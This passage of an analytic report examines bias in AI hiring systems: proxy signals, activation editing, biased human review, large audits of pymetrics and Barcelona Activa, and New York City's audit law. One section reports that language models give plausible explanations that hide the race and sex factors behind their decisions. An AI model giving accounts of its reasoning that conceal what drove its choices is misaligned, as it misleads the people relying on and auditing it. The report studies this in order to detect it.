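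Karvonen and Marks tested whether models would still show racial bias if a résumé signalled race through a college instead of a name. They removed the names and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The four open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 2 to 8 points on average. For Gemma 3 12B the gap was 7.6 points, compared with 10.3 when the résumés had names, so the line about the college was enough to bring back most of the gap.

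Languages and hobbies can have the same effect. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared anonymised résumés that were equally suitable for a job but contained different cultural markers. A neutral model would choose each version half the time. When the résumés differed only in the language the candidate spoke, all four models tested most often chose the version associated with Chinese applicants, although no job explicitly required a language.

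An employer can easily delete a list of languages, as *Beyond the Name* points out, but the prose can also reveal an applicant's identity, as with the gendered wording that Keita and colleagues tested. Sex is even harder to hide in some languages. A German résumé may call a man an *Analyst* and a woman an *Analystin*, so an employer has to neutralise the grammar as well as the name. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) anonymised and neutralised German résumés, then trained simple classifiers to guess sex and ethnicity from the remaining words. Designers check trained models for proxies in the same way. It would be reassuring if a classifier guessed no better than chance, though a large language model might still pick up something that a simple classifier misses.

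Removing all these details would also remove evidence of merit, as with proxies in a trained classifier. *Small Changes, Big Impact* gives the example of a robotics club, which may hint at an applicant's background but also suggests an interest in technology. The problem is greater with a college degree.

Redaction can also make later checks harder. In 2021 Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new users for their sex and hid names and photos from its recruiters. When two researchers later checked whether men and women were getting equal attention, they had to infer many users' sex from first names, which the company still had on file. In a test, this worked for about 94.5% of users. Employers can avoid the problem by storing identity data separately, where auditors can reach it but recruiters and the model cannot.

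### Editing how a model represents race and sex

Karvonen and Marks also tried to make the model itself less sensitive to race and sex. At each layer of processing, a language model represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions, and some concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. If texts about white and Black people tend to lie at different positions along one direction, moving them all to the same position along it should make it harder for race to affect the answer.

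The method has four steps, repeated at each layer:

1. Run the model on short invented descriptions of people, and average the activations separately for the two groups. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, σ, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u), where the dot means the position of a point along u.
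4. While the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the average position along the race direction is 3 for descriptions of white people and 1 for descriptions of Black people, so the midpoint is 2. The edit moves a word in a résumé from 2.8 down to 2, or from 1.1 up to 2. Other information in the activations, such as the applicant's experience, should stay the same as long as it lies in other directions. The researchers edited race and sex together. They used the midpoint because a simpler method, setting the position to zero, badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

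The table shows the racial gap in percentage points, averaged across the four instructions and calculated from the researchers' raw figures. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, before and after the edit.

| Model | Bare request | With Meta's details | With details and editing | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Black +0.5 | Black +2.1 | White +0.5 | 75.7%, 75.2% |
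| Gemma 3 12B | White +0.7 | Black +10.3 | Black +0.2 | 73.2%, 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Black +0.5 | Black +3.8 | Black +0.5 | 77.3%, 76.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Black +1.9 | Black +11.6 | White +0.6 | 79.9%, 79.8% |

The edit also reduced the gaps in the college test to about 2 points or less. The researchers had found the race direction using descriptions of people, with no colleges involved, so this reduction suggests that the models had been responding to race in the college test, not only to the colleges' prestige or location.

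Some individual gaps were larger than these averages. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit, compared with 3.6 before it. The edit also raised that model's overall acceptance rate with Meta's details from 53.5% to 67%. Before the edit, it accepted 48% of candidates with white names and 59% of those with Black names; afterwards it accepted 67% of each group. If the edit had only removed the racial preference, the new rate would probably have been between the two old ones. With Mistral Small, by contrast, the rate for white names stayed at about 33% and the rate for Black names fell to match it.

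The researchers did not test whether the edited models still chose the better candidates, and an academic exam is a poor substitute for that test. They also covered only two racial groups, Black and white, and two genders, male and female. An employer concerned about age or disability would need a new direction for each and would have to check whether the edit worked as well for those traits.

### Reading the model's reasons

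A simpler safeguard, checking the explanation a model writes before its decision for any mention of race or sex, would have caught nothing in the experiments by Karvonen and Marks. In conditions where the models' decisions were clearly biased, they searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no reference to either characteristic. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed. In its longer reasoning, the model did not mention race or sex as a factor for any of them.

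In one pair, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams because skills from a military career would transfer to the job. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because the experience was mostly in the military and government. Either explanation would seem reasonable to a recruiter who read only that one.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such hidden influences. One language model reads a few applications and suggests traits that might affect the decision. Another writes versions of each application with and without the trait. The program reports a hidden bias if the tested model's decisions differ by more than chance would explain and its written reasoning cites the trait in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

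They ran the program on seven models, using 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. In hiring, it found hidden preferences for women and for applicants with Black-associated names, each worth about 3 to 5 points. It also found that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, a bias the program had not been told to look for. Across hiring, lending and university admissions, a third of the reported biases had margins of error that included zero, so those biases may not be real.

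For many other combinations of model and trait, the trait appeared in the explanations, although the program also counted statements that it was "not a factor" as mentions. A mention of race or sex is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence is very weak evidence that the decision was fair. Arcuschin and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers, so an employer could use it without access to the model's internals.

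### Asking people to check the recommendations

In one survey that the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. This protects applicants only if the reviewers notice bad advice and depart from it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether they do. (Two of the researchers, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, had earlier found the preference for white names in embedding models.)

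The analysis covered 528 people in the United States, recruited online, who made decisions in 1,526 hiring scenarios. For each job, a participant saw five male candidates: two white, two of another race, and one who lacked the qualifications. The first four were equally qualified, and their names and student or cultural associations signalled their race. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men of one race and one of the other.

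All participants began without advice, then saw three sets of recommendations, supposedly from an AI system, in random order. One set was neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real models, while the severe version recommended candidates of only one race. Some participants saw advice that favoured white candidates, and others saw the opposite.

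The table gives the results for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager. The last column is the estimated share of decisions in which people chose two white candidates.

| Advice | How often it favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
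| Moderately against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs such as housekeeper. When the bias was moderate, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. Even among participants who called the advice poor, severely biased advice against white candidates reduced the preference for white candidates in high-status jobs by about 45 points. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

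The university reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure unconscious links between race and social status. The evidence for this is weak. The order of the tasks affected how strongly choices followed racial stereotypes about jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between participants who took the test first and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also did not show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

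The design also made it easy to agree with the recommendations. The four candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse one, and a participant who saw two white men recommended for one job had little reason to suspect bias. Real recruiters also have difficulty noticing bias, because they see one shortlist at a time and a moderate bias becomes visible only across many shortlists. But they may know the job better, and they have to deal with the consequences of their choices.

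In an earlier experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They didn't accept the advice automatically, following it in about 55% of cases, but they tended to accept recommendations that matched their own preferences, and those preferences could also be discriminatory. The Lab concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

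### Recruiters who could look beyond the list

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the Washington experiment. The most relevant later evidence comes from Jobindex, and it is more favourable to human review. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 searches for candidates by the company's recruiters between April 2023 and July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) For each job, a model recommended 100 people from the database. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it, and could then search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per job on average.

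The table gives the impact ratio for women in each group of candidates.

| Group of candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations, without human review | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted from the list | 0.79 |
| People found by searching after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |

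The recruiters made the model's selection more balanced, and did so again when they searched for more people. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list first improved the later searches. This is uncertain because the recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs with and without the list may have differed in other ways. The ratios compare all the women and men in the database, whatever their occupation, so a ratio below 1 does not by itself show unequal treatment.

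Different working conditions probably explain much of the contrast with the Washington study. Participants in Washington had four minutes and five résumés, and could not look for other candidates. The Danish recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and could ignore the model. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that human involvement means little unless the person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. Good software may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI advice.

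### What an employer can use and check

Most employers buy access to a model or a finished product and cannot see its activations, so only the vendor can edit the model unless the employer runs an open model itself. The employer can still test an edited model from the outside, like any other.

| Remedy | What the employer needs | How it can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Control of the prompt | Paired tests using the complete prompt |
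| Redaction | Control of what the model receives | Try to predict sex or race from what remains |
| Editing | The model's weights, or a vendor that has them | Paired tests, plus accuracy and acceptance rates before and after |
| Human review | Reviewers with enough time, and records of their decisions | Withhold the advice from some reviewers at random and compare |

Redaction is the best place to start, because the employer loses nothing by removing details that the job does not require. An instruction is also worth adding, but only a test can show whether it works. The test has to use the real job description, company text and standard for acceptance, since any of these might change the result. It should also use the same format as the real system, for the reason Vohra and Ravikiran gave. The employer should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

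Such tests need many applications. If changing the name alters the answer in 10% of pairs, an employer needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points, but a program can submit that many in an afternoon.

Checking human review takes far more work. Suppose reviewers accept about half of all applicants, and the employer wants to know whether the AI's advice widens the gap between two groups by five percentage points. The employer would need about 12,500 human decisions, half of them made without the advice, to have the same chance of detecting that effect. Only the largest employers make that many decisions about similar jobs, so most firms that rely on human review cannot measure whether it corrects the software's bias.

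## Records of real applicants screened by deployed systems

Tests with invented applicants can show how a hiring system treats a résumé, but counting the real people it turned away requires records of its use. Vendors hold most of these records and seldom release them. One vendor, pymetrics, gave Bommasani and colleagues records of 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 for their study. The applications came from about 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to delete confidential information before publication, but it could not veto their findings.

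Most of the employers were in North America and had revenue of at least $5 billion a year, but many of the applicants lived elsewhere. Only about a third of the applicants whose country was recorded were in the United States.

### Equal enough in total, unequal by position

The recommendations easily pass the four-fifths rule when pooled across all employers and positions. Pymetrics staff had earlier published similar aggregate results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then repeated the calculation for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, counting only gaps that failed both the ratio test and the significance test.

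| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

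The last column corrects for the large number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the share of false alarms among the results it flags. It ranks the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap, starting with the smallest. With m tests, it finds the last one in the ranking that satisfies

p₍k₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m

and accepts that test and every test ranked above it. With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the first and 0.005 for the tenth. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms, which would be four of the 82 positions for Black applicants.

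The best group's rate in a position, used for comparison, may also be high partly by chance. But the same procedure flagged only six positions for Hispanic applicants, so this cannot explain 82 flagged positions. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcing the law, since the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications Black applicants submitted. This share is far above 10.6% because the flagged positions were popular, drawing more than twice the average number of Black applicants. Popularity also makes it easier for a gap to reach statistical significance. Of all Black applicants, 30.70% applied to at least one of these positions. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 115,317 applications (14.74%) and 18.53% of applicants.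 The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.

If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each position, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Dividing by the number of applications gives average gaps in the flagged positions of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 points for Asian applicants, which are hard to dismiss as technical breaches of a threshold.

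After correction, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions and 13.9% of business and finance positions, but only 3.1% of sales positions. However, half of the tested positions had no occupation code, and some categories were very small.

Sex alone made much less difference, with seventeen positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men. Adverse impact was more common when sex and race were combined. 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35.43% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Part of the increase is arithmetical, because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest group's rate, which is the benchmark for the others.

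### How pooling hides a gap

A pooled figure can mislead. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. Screening for the first job favours group A, and screening for the second favours group B by the same amount. These differences cancel out when the results are pooled.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 |
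| Second job | 36 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 96 of 200 | 96 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job falls far short of the four-fifths rule, but pooling the jobs gives equal selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

Pooling can also hide a gap that favors the same group in every job, if the groups apply for different jobs. In the next example, group B does worse in both jobs, but most of its members apply for the warehouse job, which accepts more people.

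| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst job | 120 of 300 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 208 of 400 (52%) | 0.96 |

In the pooled figures, group B appears to be slightly ahead.

The first pattern probably explains little of the pymetrics result, because large gaps against white applicants were rare. More likely, pooling diluted the large gaps with results from many positions where Black applicants did about as well as others, or where most people passed. The published figures fit this explanation. The extra 11,513 recommendations would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, which is above the white rate, so the flagged positions alone account for more than the entire pooled difference.

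The Uniform Guidelines test for adverse impact job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues call a purely pooled analysis "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of them. A client deciding whether to use a model to fill an analyst job learns very little from a ratio that includes applicants for warehouse jobs at another company. Guidance on New York City's bias-audit law nevertheless appears to allow vendors to pool data from several employers.

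Testing by position only works when each position has enough applicants. The researchers were able to test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. A vendor whose clients are small firms might have hardly any positions with enough applicants to test. Statisticians can partly solve this problem by comparing the groups within each position and then adding up the differences. This removes the distortion in the warehouse example, but gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out.

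### What the records leave out

Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues could not count affected people who did not report their race, and could not test positions where too few people did. They therefore expect that they have underestimated the total amount of adverse impact. That argument is sound for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if the people who reported their race played the games differently from those who did not.

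Geography makes the result for Asian applicants especially hard to interpret. The survey used American racial categories, but India was the second most common country of residence and London the most common city. Where a position drew applicants from several countries, a gap between Asian and white applicants may partly reflect differences between countries. An American court would also want to know which of the flagged positions American law covered.

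Even for those, adverse impact is only the first step of a claim. Without data on job performance, the researchers could not tell whether the scores were job-related. They also could not judge whether a less discriminatory model was available at a similar cost, because they could not see how pymetrics had developed each model.

### Rejected by every employer

When someone applies to several companies that use the same vendor, the companies' judgments may have a lot in common. Pymetrics reused game results, so its models for different companies often assessed the same record of play. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models in use at more than one company, and an applicant who failed one of these at the first company was certain to fail it at the second.

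To measure how often people were rejected everywhere, the researchers compared the data with what would happen if each decision were independent of the others. For a person who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k, the chance of rejection from all of them would be:

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If every position rejected half of its applicants, this would be about 6% for four applications and 0.1% for ten. The researchers used the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to and averaged the results.

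The real rates of total rejection were higher than this baseline for every number of applications. Of the 35,712 applicants who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, while only 522 applied to exactly ten, and 4% of them (about 21 people) were rejected from all ten. Most people in the data (84%) applied only once, so they could not have been rejected repeatedly through pymetrics.

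For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the 83,000 invented applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large American companies. They treated résumés as one person's if the name and other signals of identity, such as age group and club memberships, matched. The share of these people rejected by every company they applied to was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently.

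| Applications per invented person | Rejected everywhere, predicted | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The differences between the columns are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the extra repeated rejection in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to having one provider assess everyone.

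The contrast is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so no fictitious applicant was consistently stronger or weaker. Real applicants differ, so employers will tend to reject the same weak ones even if they share no vendor. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of success at any company, the other half have a 20% chance, and the companies decide separately. Each company accepts 50% overall, so the baseline predicts that 6% of people who apply to four companies will be rejected by all four. The true figure would be about 21%, nearly all from the weaker half.

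Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality, so some of the repeated rejection at pymetrics could reflect real differences in suitability. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to companies that use different vendors, but no single vendor has those records.

### Would applying more widely help?

To find out how applicants would have fared elsewhere, the researchers used the scores that 495 models gave to 939 of 1,000 randomly sampled applicants. No one was rejected by every model, and the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them, or 11%.

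Nobody applies for every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also ran a more realistic version of the analysis. For each person, they took the models that had assessed her and added every model that shared at least one applicant with them, which raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. The share of people rejected by every model drawn fell below 0.1% only when 25 models were drawn, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

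Applicants' prospects vary widely around that average. If only 11% of models would recommend an applicant and she applied to ten at random, she would have about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendations. With 25 applications, the chance would still be about 6%. She would have no way of knowing that so few models would recommend her, and a recommendation would only get her application in front of a recruiter.

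Discrimination law does little to help such a person unless the rejections are linked to a protected characteristic. For example, a man who gets low scores from every model for playing a gambling game too boldly is treated the same as anyone else who plays that way. Regulators would also struggle to notice the pattern, because the workforce reports that large American employers have filed do not track applicants from one company to another.

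When many employers rely on one vendor, an outage could also delay hiring at thousands of them, and competitors that pool data to train a common model may compete less for staff. Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers, told the Financial Times that a dominant vendor's quirks can now spread across a whole sector (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

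### What data from 2018 to 2022 can say about current tools

The records end in December 2022, just as chatbots were becoming widely available, and Stanford HAI notes that vendors are now building tools with language models and agents. The records also come from a single vendor that screened applicants with games, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that résumé screening may work differently. The 10.6% figure is therefore not an estimate for hiring software in general or for a language model reading résumés in 2026.

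The lesson about measurement also applies to language-model screening, since any vendor can pool its results. It is harder to predict whether the same applicants would be rejected repeatedly. Products from different companies can reject the same people if they depend on the same underlying model, and a few developers supply the language models in many products. But employers write different prompts, and a language model's answers can vary between identical requests, which would make it less common for an applicant to be rejected everywhere. No comparable set of records from language-model screening appears to be public.

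### Why an earlier audit passed pymetrics

In 2020, Wilson and colleagues from Northeastern University examined the same company, pymetrics, and concluded that it "passed the audit". They checked whether the company's code tested each model for adverse impact before a client used it, as its documentation described. They had the source code and seven completed notebooks, the files in which pymetrics staff built models for particular clients. Only one notebook came with its data, and its model met the four-fifths rule in the test data at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

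The test data came from the bias group, made up of past players who had applied to the company's earlier clients and had chosen to state their race and sex. Wilson and colleagues warned that these players might not resemble the people who would apply for a particular job.

Both studies can be right, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a bank's model passes 50% of white players and 42% of Black players in the bias group. The ratio is 0.84, so pymetrics releases the model. Many of the bank's real white applicants already work in finance and play the games much as the bank's own staff do. The model passes 62% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants, so the ratio falls to 0.73. The position shows adverse impact even though the code worked as the auditors described.

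Pymetrics told the auditors that it also tested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. Those checks should have caught the bank's model, but they were outside the scope of the audit. The company's documentation, which Wilson and colleagues quote in their full report, called for a separate test for every combination of position and location. The later researchers also preferred testing by position.

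It is unclear why so many gaps remained. Pymetrics may have found some of them only after thousands of people had applied, and it may have later replaced some of the 82 models. Another possible reason is a rule in the same documentation that excluded any group making up less than 2% of the data for a position. If 5,000 people stated their race and 90 of them were Black, the company would have skipped the comparison, although 90 people are enough to reveal a large gap.

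The scope of the 2020 audit explains the different conclusions better than its funding by pymetrics does. But the full report's summary says that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule", which a client could easily take as a promise about its own applicants.

### Seven stages at a public employment agency

The pymetrics records cover one step of hiring. In August 2026, Galdón-Clavell published an audit that followed candidates through a whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. It used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The audit divides the process into seven stages and lists what the agency could not check at each.

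| Stage | What happens | What the agency cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sets the requirements, hours and salary | Whether requirements exclude people needlessly, as no one has to review them |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes on the vacancy | Whether analysts make consistent decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
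| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | How the matching works, and which filters the analyst used |
| 5. Results | The platform returns some of the profiles | Who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates | Why the analyst included or rejected someone |
| 7. Handover | The employer interviews and hires | What happened to most of the people on the shortlist |

At the fourth stage, TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, which creates a risk of discrimination. Nobody can tell how often they used these filters.

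Registered men and women appear to be hired at similar rates. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference is not statistically significant. But this ratio is one of the least reliable figures in the audit because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers.

The picture changes at the sixth stage, when Galdón-Clavell breaks down the shortlists by type of job.

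| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in jobs that offered better pay or longer hours. In property and architecture, they made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Even before shortlisting, women were matched to lower-paid vacancies, with an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for men. The average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors. The difference in shortlisting rates was larger among older candidates. Analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men aged 46 to 55 and 10.4% of the women in that age group.

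Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts did the matching. But the data do not include skills, qualifications or experience. Men and women matched to the same kind of job may have differed in ways that an employer could legitimately consider, and the audit cannot separate those differences from the effects of the software or the analysts' choices.

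Other findings are more alarming and less certain. Only 3.51% of the entries for non-binary candidates led to shortlisting, compared with 11.89% for men, but there were just 285 such entries. Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted at 0.56 times the rate of Spanish candidates, and those from outside the EU at 0.63 times. The audit could not account for language skills or foreign qualifications, and 14.5% of records had no country of origin. It also reports that 0.077% of non-EU candidates were forwarded to employers, but gives the group's size as 242. The two figures cannot describe the same group, because 0.077% of 242 is less than one person.

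No candidate aged 55 or over appears in the data, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. It seems unlikely that none registered in five years, so someone may have removed them from the dataset. If they were missing from the service itself, comparing shortlisting rates could not have revealed it, because a group with no candidates has no shortlisting rate.

The results also depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate halved over the same period, from roughly 18% to 9%, which by itself would shrink a gap measured in percentage points. But assuming equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.87, so women's relative chances also improved. The audit found no record of a software change or deliberate correction that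 would explain the improvement. The same service would have shown serious adverse impact in an audit of 2017 alone but passed an audit of 2022 alone.

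## Audits required by law and claims published by vendors

Pymetrics and Barcelona Activa let outside researchers study their records, but most vendors and employers are free to refuse. New York City requires limited disclosure. The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring systems unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, after two postponements. The law specifies what the auditor must calculate, but an employer can keep using the system whatever the result.

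### Which hiring systems need an audit

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which systems are covered. A covered system must produce a prediction or classification, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and a computer must have chosen, at least in part, the model's inputs, their relative importance and any other settings. This includes classifiers like those of pymetrics, but not a filter that a person wrote to reject anyone with a gap in employment.

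An employer needs an audit only if it also relies heavily on the output, meaning that it uses the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that weights a model's score at 40% and an interview and a written test at 30% each needs an audit. If it weights all three equally, it probably does not, even though the model and the applicants are the same.

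The rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so software that decides who sees an advert or searches a database for people to approach appears to need no audit.

### How the auditor calculates the ratios

For a system that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. A system that only gives scores has no selection rate, so the auditor uses scoring rates instead. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample. Its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

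The auditor compares the two sexes, then seven racial and ethnic categories, and then the 14 combinations of sex and race. The table shows part of an invented example from the department's rules, in which an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit".

| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
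| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |
| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The ratio for all women is above 0.8, but the ratio for Asian women is far below it, so comparing by sex and race together reveals a gap that comparing by sex alone would miss. The figure for Asian women is based on 12 people, though, three of whom scored above the median. The rules do not require the auditor to test whether chance could explain a gap.

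Using the median also makes the audit less informative about more selective employers, since the impact ratio tends to fall as the cut-off rises. Suppose again that two groups' scores follow bell curves a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and that the groups are equal in size. The auditor, using the median, reports a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of all applicants, it selects 11.7% of group A and 8.3% of group B. That is a ratio of 0.70, which the employer does not have to publish.

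Local Law 144 defines its groups as those that employers are "required" to report on the EEO-1, the federal workforce report that the EEOC has voted to abolish. Once the federal requirement ends, it may be unclear whether the city's law still covers the same groups or whether the council has to amend it.

### Where the data come from

An auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the system has assessed. These records can be pooled from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the system before. The rules set no minimum contribution, so an employer with 50 applicants can rely on an audit that includes 50,000 from other employers. Pooling can hide large gaps at particular employers, as in the pymetrics records.

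If there are too few real records for what the rules call a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The summary must then explain why test data was used and how the auditor obtained it. The rules do not define what makes test data realistic.

The calculation excludes applicants whose sex or race is unknown, but the summary must state how many there are. Like pymetrics's internal rule, the city's rules let the auditor omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, regardless of how many people are in it. The summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

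### What counts as independence

An auditor is not independent if it has ever helped to use, develop or distribute the system. During the audit, it also may not have an employment relationship with, or a significant financial interest in, the vendor or an employer that uses the system. An auditor that hopes the same client will hire it again can still qualify as independent. Auditors do not need a licence.

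Auditors also depend on others for data. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, but the vendor often holds the records. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the published audit results, cites interviews in which auditors described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. It recommends that future laws give auditors more access to the systems themselves.

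### Publication without a pass mark

The employer must post the results on the employment section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. At least ten business days before using the system, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the system assesses. In the notice, it must explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation for a disability, if one is available. The department's rules do not require employers to offer an alternative process, although DLA Piper, a law firm, describes this as a right to opt out.

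The city's law sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the "culture fit" example could publish the figure of 0.33 for Asian women and keep scoring applicants the same way. The city's published guidance confirms that employers need not act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other laws still apply. New York State has amended its human rights law on disparate impact, and the amended text includes a test of whether a practice with a less discriminatory effect could serve the same business need. An applicant might therefore use a published ratio as evidence in a claim under state law, even as federal agencies retreat from such cases.

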